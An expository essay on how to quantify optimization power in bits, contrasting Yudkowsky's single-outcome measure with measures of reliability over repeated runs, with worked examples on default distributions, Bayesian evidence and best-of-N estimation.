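# Measuring Optimization by One Outcome or by Reliability across Runs

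## How can optimization be measured from a single outcome?

Optimization, in the broad sense common in the theory of agents, is any process that produces better results, by some standard, than would have occurred without it. Examples include natural selection, an engineer designing a car, and a chess program choosing its moves. Some measures of optimization strength are based on a single result and how improbable a result at least that good would have been without the optimizer. Others are based on how well a system does over many runs, starting points or environments. The two approaches can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

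The best-known single-outcome measure comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Optimization* (2008), he gave the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, and even fewer would be as good as a Corolla. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the designers' optimization by how small a fraction of the arrangements would be at least that good. He set out the idea at length six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

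### From an ordering to a number of bits

An outcome is one way things might turn out: an arrangement of atoms, a final chess position, the state of a room. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best. It allows ties, and it carries no information about the size of the gaps between ranks. With a set of outcomes and an ordering in hand, the calculation is short. Take the outcome that actually occurred, count every outcome at least as good (including the outcome itself), and divide by the number of all outcomes. The fraction is the chance that a blind random pick would have done as well. The score is minus the logarithm of that fraction, to base 2:

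score(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

The unit is the bit, as in information theory, and each further bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that the target takes up. A one-in-a-million target scores just under 20 bits, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real optimizers produce results far more improbable than one in a trillion. Shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also means that scores on unrelated problems add. If an optimizer lands in the top quarter of one problem (2 bits) and the top eighth of another (3 bits), the joint target takes up 1/32 of the joint space, which is 5 bits.

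Eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, with X7 the best, show the measure at work.

| State reached | States at least as good | Share of the space | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

Even without an optimizer, a random pick reaches X4 or better half the time and so scores at least one bit. Alex Altair notes this oddity in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He suggests that an average state should perhaps score zero and the worst state less than zero, and he expects the difference in score between two states to be more useful than either score alone. He also gives an example with ties, using three coins where more heads is better. Three heads scores 3 bits, but two heads scores only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences do at least as well (three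 with two heads and one with three).

### What an ordering leaves out

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to express how much better one outcome is than another. The score above does not depend on the size of these differences. If X7 had a utility of ten trillion instead of 7, it would still be the best state and would still score 3 bits.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then writing on the risks of advanced AI, objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A solution ten thousand bits harder to find might be only slightly better than what people already have. One commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, a hundred extra bits can add little. The reply seems right, but it implies that bits don't measure how much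 is at stake.

The arbitrary scale of utility functions is an obstacle to using utilities in the measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves those choices unchanged, so a score that changed under either operation would depend on a convention.

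MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, tried a version that avoids this. They measure every utility from the worst outcome upward, and calculate what fraction of the expected utility available without an optimizer comes from outcomes at least as good as the one obtained. If the eight states have utilities 0 to 7, the total is 28 and X7 contributes 7, so X7 scores 2 bits; X6 scores about 1.1. Rescaling and shifting now make no difference, but the score depends heavily on the worst outcome. Adding a ninth state with utility −1,000 and no chance of occurring makes X7 contribute 1,007 out of 8,028, which raises its score to almost 3 bits. They abandon the proposal because of this sensitivity, though they describe the effect as pushing the score arbitrarily low. Under their formula, however, the score rises toward the value that the ordering alone would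 give, because the eight states have nearly equal utilities when measured from a much worse outcome.

Altair argues that measuring optimization does not require utilities, because a utility function is a tool for choosing between gambles and a finished result is not a gamble. For example, someone who values money and someone who values the logarithm of money rank all definite sums the same way and disagree only about lotteries. So an ordering of outcomes may well be enough to measure optimization from a single outcome.

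### Improbable compared with what?

Counting states treats them all as equally likely before the optimizer gets to work, which is rarely true. Yudkowsky's second remark in *Measuring Optimization Power* corrects this: the quantity is how improbable the event is "in the absence of optimization", relative to some prior measure over outcomes. The name for that prior measure here is the default distribution, written p. It gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did nothing. The general form of the measure, which will go by the name of outcome score, is then

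outcome score(x) = −log₂ P(a result at least as good as x), with P the probability under p.

Counting is the special case in which p is uniform over all outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the general form even for finite sets, and interpret p as someone's beliefs about what happens under no action or some default action.

Every score now depends strongly on p. The discussion under their post contains an example. A robot tidies a room that the observer thinks had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy otherwise, so the robot scores 11 bits. In a house where somebody would have tidied up half the time anyway, the same robot would score 1 bit for the same tidy room.

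The baseline also limits how high an optimizer can score. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a machine whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The machine vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It scores about one bit, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails anyway. A careless baseline can also make a score far too high. Suppose we list one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in various ways, rank the lawful outcome highest, and measure optimization by counting outcomes. Any stone lying on the ground would then count as a tremendous optimizer. With a sensible p, the lawful outcome has a probability near 1, so the stone scores almost nothing.

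So the measurement depends heavily on p, which the observer has to choose. Armstrong raised this problem by asking what exactly "a million random tries" means. Altair gives the example of a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from a distant planet. The observer could spread p evenly over the whole volume of space containing both planets, over all outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or over all orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more the observer takes as known, the less surprising the landing is and the fewer bits of optimization it counts as.

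Researchers have used different baselines. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) collects several from related work: an agent that takes no action, a system that performs no optimization, and an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a map from an initial distribution over states to a new one. This definition includes the baseline, because an optimizer with zero optimizing power leaves the initial distribution unchanged.

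The choice of baseline is fairly natural in some settings. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguishes selection from control. In selection, an algorithm tries many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one, as a program searching for good settings does. All the candidates can be inspected, so anyone can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. The alternatives to that path exist only as counterfactuals, so somebody has to define them before there is a baseline.

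One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem", because knowing that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley is most of what it takes to know which tasks are hard. The reply suggested an experiment that compares how a messy room ends up with a robot in it and how the same room ends up without the robot. This works well for rooms but helps much less with events that happen once, such as the evolution of life on Earth.

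The bits also don't measure effort. Suppose the task is to write 10 million binary digits in which no two neighbours are equal. Only two strings qualify, one starting with 0 and one with 1, so success scores 9,999,999 bits against a uniform baseline. If the task is instead to write 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as a music file, vastly more strings qualify and the score is lower. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and the song is much harder to produce. When a commenter raised this, Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string only looks easy because a person immediately sees the short program for it, and that it would be the harder target for someone testing random strings against a black box. His eighth remark argues more generally that people rate "obvious" solutions as unimpressive because their own minds already make those solutions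 probable, which amounts to using a human as the baseline instead of random noise. *Optimization* accounts for effort separately, by suggesting that one divide the bits by the resources spent.

### Printers, and worlds without the optimizer

The score also depends on the size of the outcome space. Consider an agent that must print a non-negative whole number, prefers smaller numbers, and prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of 10^10 possible outputs and scores 33.2 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, 0 scores 66.4 bits, even though the task is no harder, because there are more worse numbers the agent could have printed. With no limit on digits, the score is infinite. If the agent instead prefers larger numbers and there is no limit, it scores zero whether it prints one million or one billion, because almost all possible numbers are larger.

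A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had made a related complaint about search problems. Finding the shortest program that reproduces the human genome is much the same job whether the list of candidates stops at one gigabyte or at ten. These cases are strong objections to the uniform baseline but weaker objections to the general outcome score, because a p that puts most of its weight on short programs or small numbers hardly changes when the list grows longer. But that choice of p then needs justifying, and with no agent there, the printer would quite possibly have printed nothing.

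Comparing an outcome with its default probability raises a conceptual problem, because a complete outcome is a state of the whole world, including whether the optimizer, S, exists. If X0 to X7 are equally likely by default, they are eight worlds without S. The world that S brings about contains S, so strictly it is none of the eight, and its default probability is zero. To score X6-with-S, one has to treat it as the same world as X6-without-S "apart from S", and it is hard to say what that means when S may alter a great deal. Some of the pairs may not even exist, because if S would never let X0 happen, X0-with-S is an impossible world.

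The usual solution is coarse-graining, which means describing worlds by a few features and ignoring the rest. The robot example works easily because "tidy" and "untidy" describe a room equally well with or without a robot in it. When the optimizer affects most of what matters, choosing which features to ignore is a substantial decision, and the formula doesn't help with it.

### A plan in place of a result

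In his sixth remark, Yudkowsky describes how to score a plan instead of an outcome. Someone who has a utility function, and who either knows the probabilities of the plan's consequences or measures the consequences repeatedly, can ask how "improbably" high the plan's expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. *Optimization* had described this as counting the plans with equal or greater expected utility. An ordering of outcomes is no longer enough, because a plan leads to a gamble over outcomes. The judge also needs a probability distribution, and will underestimate the planner if the planner's distribution is better. Yudkowsky says the chief sign of this is that the planner keeps achieving more utility on average than the judge expected.

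Later writers extended the idea from plans to policies (complete rules for acting, based on what one has observed), while MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel kept the outcome score and averaged it over the results an action might bring. Both changes respond to an ambiguity, already present in 2008, about whether the score describes a result or the system that produced it. *Optimization* credits the bits to the optimizer, since an optimizer that exerts 20 bits of power "can hit" a target that is one in a million. The sixth remark contrasts the optimization of a plan with the "negentropy", or degree of order, of a final outcome, and Altair treats the score as a property of a single state. The formula uses one result, an ordering and p, and the system at work appears in it only as what p leaves out.

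## Why does a lucky success score as high as a skilled one?

It is unclear whether the outcome score describes a result or the system behind it, and this matters once luck is involved. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, a 2012 essay that tries to put the idea into equations, quotes another of Yudkowsky's formulations, which starts from "the observed outcome" and ends with the power of the process, expressed as "the improbabilities that it can produce". Both a process that opens a safe every time and one that opens it once in a million attempts can produce an open safe. A summary from the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, explicitly ties the score to the process. As relayed by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, the less likely the goals were to be fulfilled without the process, the more powerful the process is.

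### Two ways to reach 20 bits

A lock has 2^20 (1,048,576) settings, and only one opens it. Someone who doesn't know the combination sets the dials once at random, and the lock opens. If the default distribution p also picks one setting at random, the default probability of doing this well is 1 in 1,048,576, so the outcome score is 20 bits.

Suppose an automatic watering system looks after a fresh tray of seedlings every week. An untended tray could end up anywhere from dead to thriving, and the system gets each tray into a condition that only the best quarter of untended trays would reach. That scores 2 bits a week, which adds up to 20 bits after ten weeks, because ten untended trays would all do this well with probability (1/4)^10 = 1/2^20. The two records are equally improbable by default.

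A lucky success and a skilled one call for very different predictions. Suppose someone resets the lock to a new random combination before the next try, so the guesser can't reuse the old one, and the watering system succeeds with 95% of trays.

| | Guesser | Watering system |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Chance of success on the next run | 1 in 1,048,576 | 95% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten more runs | about 1 in 105,000 | practically 1 |
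| Most likely total from ten more runs | 0 bits | 20 bits |

The guesser is a lucky selector, a system that gets one very improbable good result but would rarely get it again. The watering system is a weak controller, a system that gets a modestly good result nearly every time. They differ in reliability, the probability that a system meets a stated target over repeated runs, starting points or environments.

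Describing a system's reliability requires both p and the achieved distribution q, which gives the probability of each outcome when the optimizer acts. For the watering system, q assigns 95% probability to an event that has 25% probability under p. For the guesser, q and p are the same, so nothing was optimizing the lock in the ordinary sense. The outcome score is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include q.

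Other systems could also open the lock and score 20 bits. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and would then have far more optimization power than Einstein. The commenter wanted to separate power from intelligence, but the example also applies to reliability. Someone who knows the lock's combination opens it every time, but does no better than the guesser on any other lock.

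Exhaustive search is an intermediate case. A machine that tries one setting per second needs a little over twelve days to try them all, so with two weeks it always opens the lock. With ten minutes it tries 600 settings and has a chance of about 1 in 1,750, but a success still scores 20 bits against the same baseline of one random try. In the comments under *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic complained that exhaustive search gets the highest possible score if there is no time limit. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, and that a search which runs out of time achieves nothing. On that view, which seems right, the machine with two weeks and the machine with ten minutes are different systems, but a success scores 20 bits for either.

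### The lottery objection

A commenter on another of Armstrong's 2012 posts about the measure compared using it to crediting a lottery win to good judgment. Winning doesn't make buying the ticket wise, since the buyer could expect to lose money. By this analogy, judging an optimizer by the outcome it achieved would be the same mistake.

The outcome score can rank a worse choice above a better one. In a made-up example, a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 10 million chance of paying $5 million, so a buyer loses $1.50 on average. The default is a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to buy, and who therefore has a 1 in 20 million chance of winning. A buyer who wins scores 24.3 bits, while a person who keeps the $2 scores 1 bit, because the default does at least that well half the time.

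As a fix, the commenter proposed looking at the worst result the process achieves over a set of starting states, or at the expected result after assigning probabilities to those states. This was immediately corrected to say that the measure should be how small a share of the possible outcomes is better than that worst or expected result, rather than the result's utility.

The worst-case version gives the guesser no credit for luck. If the possible combinations are the starting states and the guesser always tries the same setting, the lock opens from one starting state and stays shut from the other 1,048,575. The worst result is a closed lock, worth 0 bits. A guesser who picks settings at random could fail from any starting state, so the worst case must also cover the system's own randomness. But this version also gives the watering system 0 bits if it fails with one tray in twenty and a failed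 tray is a dead one. Any system scores the same as blind guessing if the list includes even one hopeless starting state.

The expected-result version, taken literally, fails more surprisingly because it gives the guesser 20 bits even when the lock stays closed. If an open lock has a utility of 1 and a closed lock has a utility of 0, the guesser's expected utility is about one millionth, slightly better than a closed lock. Only an open lock is at least that good, and its default probability is 1 in 1,048,576, which gives 20 bits. This happens because the method averages the utilities before converting to bits. Averaging the bits themselves gives the guesser about 0.00002 bits, and later writers took that approach.

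Armstrong replied that the commenter had objected to a part of the post where every option was a certain outcome. There, anyone who can choose whether to win the lottery should obviously choose to win. The post later allowed uncertain results. In that setting, one could treat buying a lottery ticket as the achievement, and buying a ticket generally has negative expected value.

This is a fair defence of the examples, because when Armstrong writes that a system "can make X6 happen", there is no luck to mistake for skill. However, the reply also concedes most of the objection. The guesser cannot make the lock open, and an observer who finds it open cannot tell whether the system behind it could have made this happen or merely tried something that worked. And if the achievement is having the ticket rather than winning, one is scoring a gamble instead of an outcome, which requires utilities and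 not just an ordering. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* similarly suggests comparing the distribution over futures without the process to the distribution after the process has acted, instead of looking at a single result.

### Scores that grow with use

So far, adding up ten small scores has counted in the watering system's favour. But adding scores gives an odd result when we ask how strong a system is. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with a simplified Rubik's cube that has eight possible states. Six states are tied for worst, the seventh is better, and the eighth, the solved puzzle, is best.

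One machine always solves the puzzle, and each solution scores log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, the total is 6 bits, and after ten rounds it is 30. The machine seems to get stronger each time it is used, although it hasn't changed.

The commenter does not think that adding bits across runs is always wrong. It seems natural that a person who plays more chess games does more optimizing, because each game is a separate part of that person's surroundings. But it seems wrong that a copy of someone's brain would become a hundred times as powerful by living through the same universe a hundred times. In both cases the sum still measures something sensible, namely how improbable the whole record would be without an optimizer. Without one, each new scramble is an independent event, so the improbabilities multiply and the bits add. With the machine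 at work, though, the same unchanged mechanism causes all the solutions.

An obvious fix is to divide by the number of runs, which gives this machine 3 bits however often it works. The comment then describes a second machine, which sometimes solves the puzzle and sometimes leaves it in the second-best state, at an unknown rate. Suppose it reaches the second-best state twice and then solves the puzzle once. The scores are 2, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 7 and an average of about 2.33 per run.

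Even the total of 7 bits depends on whether the order of the runs matters. It comes from counting the four sequences out of 512 in which the first two runs end in one of the top two states and the third ends with a solved puzzle. If the order doesn't matter, seven sequences do at least as well, and the score drops to about 6.2 bits.

The larger difficulty is that 2.33 is an average over three runs, which are too few to give a good estimate of the machine's real success rate. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from few observations by adding one to the successes and two to the trials, puts the chance of a full solution at 2/5. But the commenter points out that the true rate could be 0.9999 and the three runs unlucky, in which case the machine's true average would be almost 3 bits. That example is extreme, since a machine that good would do so badly in three runs only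 about three times in 100 million. But a machine with a true rate of 0.9 would have the same bad record in about 3% of cases, and its true average would be 2.9 bits.

Dividing by the number of runs doesn't fix the problem of the lucky guess either. The guesser has only one run, so the average is 20 bits per run, against 2 for the watering system. Their totals were equal, but the guesser's average is ten times as high.

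### Pressure, power and work

The commenter concluded that measuring a system's strength requires q, the probabilities of the results when the system is present, as well as the ordering, the default distribution and the observed result. The comment therefore splits the original idea in two. "Optimization pressure exerted" is the outcome score on a particular occasion, and optimization power is the average of that score over the results expected from the system. On this account, the guesser exerted 20 bits of pressure but has almost no power, while the watering system exerts about 2 bits of pressure a week and has about 2 bits of power.

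The commenter applies the distinction to a human life. Perhaps one person has exerted a trillion bits of pressure on the universe, but if the universe were rerun many times from that person's birth, with a few irrelevant details changed each time, the average might be only a million. The trillion would then greatly overstate the person's power. (The commenter calls it an underestimate, which must be a slip.) This example doesn't fit well with the commenter's other claim that pressure and power are nearly equal for systems that optimize only once, such as humans. Luck can't be averaged out over a single run, so if anything the gap should be harder to notice in such systems.

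The vocabulary isn't standard. Another commenter under the same post uses "pressure" to mean effort, such as the number of rounds in a search multiplied by the resources each round uses, and contrasts it with the power that outsiders observe in the results. In that sense, the guesser exerted almost no pressure.

Yudkowsky had touched on repeated use in the 2008 essay, in a remark about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their optimization once, while the program has to optimize separately in every game. Yudkowsky was discussing what impresses people, and said that someone who sees an obvious program that solves many problems will find all the solutions together no more impressive than the writing of the program. The puzzle commenter wondered whether this was the same distinction as the one between pressure and power. It seems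 to be different, because the Deep Blue remark concerns where to draw the baseline, and the puzzle comment concerns what a system would do if it ran again. Each win adds many bits if p describes a player who makes random legal moves, and hardly any if p describes a world that already contains the program, but neither score measures how often Deep Blue wins.

*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* offers a way to make that choice of baseline explicit. Any optimizer whose contribution one wants to leave out, such as the human researchers behind an AI system, goes into the default probabilities. The essay also renames the quantity. It argues that the bits measure "work", in analogy with physics, where work is force multiplied by the distance an object moves. It counts the work as the difference between two scores:

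work = outcome score of the final state − outcome score of the starting state

With the eight equally likely states in the earlier table, moving a system from X4 to X7 is 3 − 1 = 2 bits of work, and leaving it in X7 is 0 bits. Power would then be work divided by time, in bits per second, and one could also measure efficiency in bits per joule or per computing operation.

The renaming solves the problem of the puzzle machine. A crane that lifts ten crates does ten times the work of a crane that lifts one, but nobody concludes that the first crane is stronger. The essay suggests that the renaming also answers Armstrong's objections to the measure. It does help with complaints that the score isn't an intrinsic strength, because work isn't meant to be one.

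Measuring optimization per second doesn't separate luck from skill. Suppose the guess at the lock took one second and each of the watering system's ten runs took one minute. The guesser did 20 bits of work in one second, and the watering system did 20 bits in 600 seconds. By analogy with physical power, the guesser is 600 times as powerful. The rate describes only what a system did during one period, so it doesn't measure reliability, which depends on what the system would do in other periods.

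### Events that happen once

The outcome score is still useful when the question is about a single result. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch into the right position is one bit of optimization, and someone who spun it blindly and got the right position would also score one bit. If there will be another switch, people in the saved world have good reason to care which of these happened. Otherwise, both cases leave them equally well off, so the equal scores are correct.

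Armstrong similarly defended measuring actual results. By this measure, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Armstrong didn't see this as a drawback, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system is in practice, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. This justifies counting the king's throne but doesn't quite justify counting luck, because the king can rely on having the throne tomorrow, while a lucky guesser can't rely on guessing right again.

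A stronger reason to keep the outcome score is that reliability is hard to measure for events that nobody can repeat. The missile in Demski's *Selection vs Control* flies only one path, so p is already hypothetical. If the conditions of that flight will never recur, q is hypothetical too, since it describes flights that never took place. The outcome score needs one hypothetical distribution and one fact, while any measure of reliability needs two hypothetical distributions unless someone can run the system again.

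The score measures how far out in the default distribution a result lies, whether an optimizer or chance put it there. Suppose that the first molecule able to copy itself was a strand of RNA 30 bases long, that it formed by accident, and that only one sequence would have worked. Each position can hold one of four bases, so a random strand had a 1 in 4^30 chance of being the right one, which is 60 bits. Very little on Earth's surface would look the same without that accident, but no optimizer caused it.

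The number of attempts also matters. If 2^20 people (about a million) each make one random guess at their own lock, the chance that at least one lock opens is about 63%. Someone who interviews only the winner and uses a single guess as the baseline gets 20 bits. If p covers all the guesses, the result "at least one lock is open" scores about 0.66 bits. The same correction applies to the RNA strand, which scores 60 bits if p describes one chance assembly and far fewer if p describes every strand that ever formed on every planet where one could.

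## How much does one success reveal about the system behind it?

A single result is some evidence about whether a guesser or a skilled system produced it, even though either could have. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky claims that the outcome score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the method of revising beliefs according to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. He concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers.

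A commenter replied that this looks like the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and the outcome score is the negative logarithm of such a probability. In the commenter's counterexample, every possible optimizer achieves at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

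### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the result that actually occurred, without adding in all the better ones, and compares it under the two hypotheses:

evidence in bits = log₂ (probability of this result with an optimizer ÷ probability of this result without one)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. Multiplying it by an observer's prior odds that an optimizer is present gives the posterior odds. In the counterexample the ratio is zero, which rules out the optimizer. In a milder version, 1% of optimizers score below 100 bits, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A score close to 10 bits is then almost seven times as likely without an optimizer as with one.

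Let t be the default probability of doing at least as well as the observed result, so that the outcome score is −log₂ t. If outcomes vary continuously and there is no optimizer, t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since chance reaches the best 1% of results 1% of the time. Its probability density is therefore 1 everywhere in that range, and the likelihood ratio is the density of t when an optimizer acts. The evidence would equal the outcome score at every level only if that density were 1/t. No optimizer has this density, because the area under 1/t between 0 and 1 is infinite and the area under a probability density is 1. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) proves the general rule that an increasing function f turns every p-value into a valid Bayes factor only if the area under 1/f is at most 1. Using the p-value itself as the Bayes factor, f(p) = p, fails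 this test.

The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's reasoning works if an optimizer is as likely to exert any number of bits as any other. This is nearly right, but the number of bits needs an upper limit. If every score from 0 to 100 bits is equally likely, the evidence is the outcome score minus 6.1 bits, so a 20-bit result gives 13.9 bits of evidence. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) recommends a shortcut for fields that report only p-values. Under a fairly mild assumption about how results are distributed when there is a real effect, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/(−e × t × ln t), where t is the p-value and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 20-bit result, the limit is about 28,000, or 14.8 bits.

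The objection is weaker when the result is the best one possible, because there are no better results to add in. If a lock has only one working setting, opening it provides the full 20 bits of evidence that someone knew the combination rather than guessed it.

Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^30, so an observer who decides afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence could credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this case and answers that the observer has to use some of the evidence to infer the mind's preferences before inferring its power. The likelihood ratio accounts for this. A mind that is equally likely to want any of the 2^30 sequences produces the observed one with probability 1 in 2^30, the same as chance, so the ratio is 1. If the next 30 tosses repeat the sequence, the observer already has a definite preference to test, and the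 repetition is worth close to the full 30 bits.

An outcome's tiny probability under the default distribution can also mean that the distribution is wrong. Thirty heads in a row score 30 bits if the default is a fair coin. But if one coin in a million has two heads, the run is about 1,000 times as likely to have come from a two-headed coin as from a fair one. Yudkowsky similarly says that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to add that it wants to.

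### Many players and one winner

The case of a million people guessing at locks leads to a general correction. If M systems without any skill each get one try, the chance that at least one of them does as well as t is 1 − (1 − t)^M, which is close to M × t when that product is small. In bits, this gives

corrected score = outcome score − log₂ M

If 1,024 people try to guess a 20-digit binary number and one succeeds, we subtract log2(1,024) = 10 bits for the number of attempts, which leaves 10 of the original 20. With 2^20 people, the correction removes all 20. Geneticists make the same correction when they search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease. They run the equivalent of about a million independent tests and usually require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which is 24.3 bits. Subtracting 19.9 bits for the million tests leaves 4.3, which corresponds to the common threshold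 of 1 in 20.

Whether this correction is right for a particular winner depends on what one believed about the entrants beforehand. Suppose there is an even chance that exactly one of the 2^20 entrants, equally likely to be any of them, has seen the number in advance. If one person wins, there is still an even chance that the winner had seen it. Having seen the number makes a person 2^20 times as likely to win, but the chance that the cheat, if there was one, would be this person is only 1 in 2^20, so the two factors cancel. Suppose instead that every entrant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having seen the number, however many people enter. The odds that a winner had seen it are then about 1,050 to 1, and extra entrants don't change them. So subtracting log₂ M is right if the expected number of cheats stays the same as the competition grows, but not if it grows in proportion to the number of entrants.

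A similar bias affects anyone who picks the system with the highest score when scores are noisy. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the highest estimates tend to be too high, and recommends combining each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule before choosing, which pulls the highest estimates down.

### The best of N random draws

Another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. A comment on Armstrong's work, under the same 2012 post that drew the lottery objection, suggests a way to include it. One can model the system as drawing N options at random from the default distribution and keeping the best, then calculate how likely each value of N is, given how good the chosen option is.

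Each draw misses the best fraction t of outcomes with probability 1 − t, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − t)^N. Differentiating this with respect to t, and changing the sign, gives the density of the best result. Read as a function of N, it is the likelihood:

likelihood of N = N(1 − t)^(N−1)

Suppose a system keeps the best of N random draws, and a fraction t of possible outcomes are at least as good as its result. That result is unlikely if N is small, and also if N is very large, because the system should then have found something better. It is most likely when N = −1/ln(1 − t), which is almost exactly 1/t when t is small. The outcome score, log₂(1/t), is therefore roughly log₂ of the best estimate of N, so a 20-bit result corresponds to an estimate of about a million draws. The match is worse for poor results. A 1-bit result gives an estimate of N = 1.44, whose log₂ is only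 about half a bit.

This gives the bits a concrete meaning as a property of the system and limits how much evidence a result can provide. The best-fitting N makes the result about 1/(e × t) times as likely as a single random draw does. For a 20-bit result, that ratio is about 386,000, or 18.6 bits. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) reports that the statisticians Held and Ott reached the same limit for p-values. The limits match because the family of distributions they assumed is the same as the best-of-N family. If one system in a million takes the best of 2^20 draws and all the others make a single draw, a 20-bit result still comes from a single-draw system about 72% of the time.

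### How wide the error is

Computer scientists have studied the same estimation problem. A router may need to count the different addresses that have sent it traffic without having the memory to list them. One solution converts each address into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, always the same number for the same address, and stores only the largest so far. That number is the best of N draws, where N is the number of different addresses. Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues describe a version in *HyperLogLog* that uses strings of random-looking binary digits, in which a string that starts with 19 zeros and then a one suggests at least 2^20 different items. They warn that one such observation varies too much to give an accurate estimate.

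*A Statistical Analysis of Probabilistic Counting Algorithms* (Clifford and Cosma, 2008) implies that N × t very nearly follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the value of N. N × t therefore lies between 0.025 and 3.69 with 95% probability. For a 20-bit result, this puts N between about 26,500 and 3.9 million, so the result is consistent with selectors of 14.7 to 21.9 bits.

The interval extends further down than up because a weak system can far exceed its usual result by luck, while a strong system rarely falls far below its own. A system that makes 2^15 draws reaches 20 bits or more in about 3% of its runs. A system that makes 2^22 draws falls short of 20 bits in about 2% of its runs, since all four million or so draws would have to miss a one-in-a-million target.

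A Bayesian gets the same interval by assuming beforehand that every number of bits is equally plausible for N. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* instead treats every value of N as equally plausible. That prior puts most of its weight on enormous values, which raises the interval to 18.0 to 22.5 bits.

Neither interval includes N = 1, although a pure guesser can score 20 bits. The 95% is how often the method is right across all the results a system produces. Someone who looks only at the winners among a million guessers will get a wrong interval every time.

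### What more runs add

Repeated runs narrow the interval quickly at first. Clifford and Cosma's best estimate from m runs is very nearly 1 divided by the average of the m values of t, with a standard error of about N/√m. The table shows the 95% intervals when that average is 1 in 2^20.

| Number of runs | Range of N, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 to 21.9 |
| 2 | 17.0 to 21.5 |
| 4 | 18.1 to 21.1 |
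| 10 | 18.9 to 20.8 |
| 100 | 19.7 to 20.3 |

The relative error is the same for small and large N, so a strong system doesn't need more runs than a weak one. But the estimate is unreliable when there are very few runs. Cohen (2013), in *All-Distances Sketches, Revisited*, analyses an estimator that replaces m, the number of runs, with m − 1 so that it is correct on average from two runs upward. Its variance is finite only with three or more runs. Its typical relative error is 1/√(m − 2), which is 100% for three runs and 35% for ten. Cohen also proves that no other estimator that is correct on average has a smaller variance.

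Because the estimate averages the probabilities and not the scores, one poor run can outweigh several excellent ones. Three runs of 20 bits and one of 5 bits have an average score of 16.25 bits, but the estimate of N is only 128, or 7 bits. A system that took the best of a million draws would practically never score as low as 5 bits, because every draw would have to fall outside the top 1/32 of outcomes. But a system that took the best of 128 draws would hardly ever score 20 bits three times in four runs. More likely, the system isn't choosing from N random draws. Perhaps it can solve some problems and guesses at others.

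### When the system doesn't choose from random draws

The model also fits some systems that don't literally take several draws and keep the best. The comment that proposed it describes a system that picks options at random but favours better ones, with weights proportional to e^(λr), where r is the share of default outcomes that an option beats and λ sets how strongly the system favours better options. When λ is large, the results are nearly the same as taking the best of λ + 1 draws. A more common model uses utility in place of r, but it fails if very high utilities are not rare enough under p, because the weights then add up to infinity.

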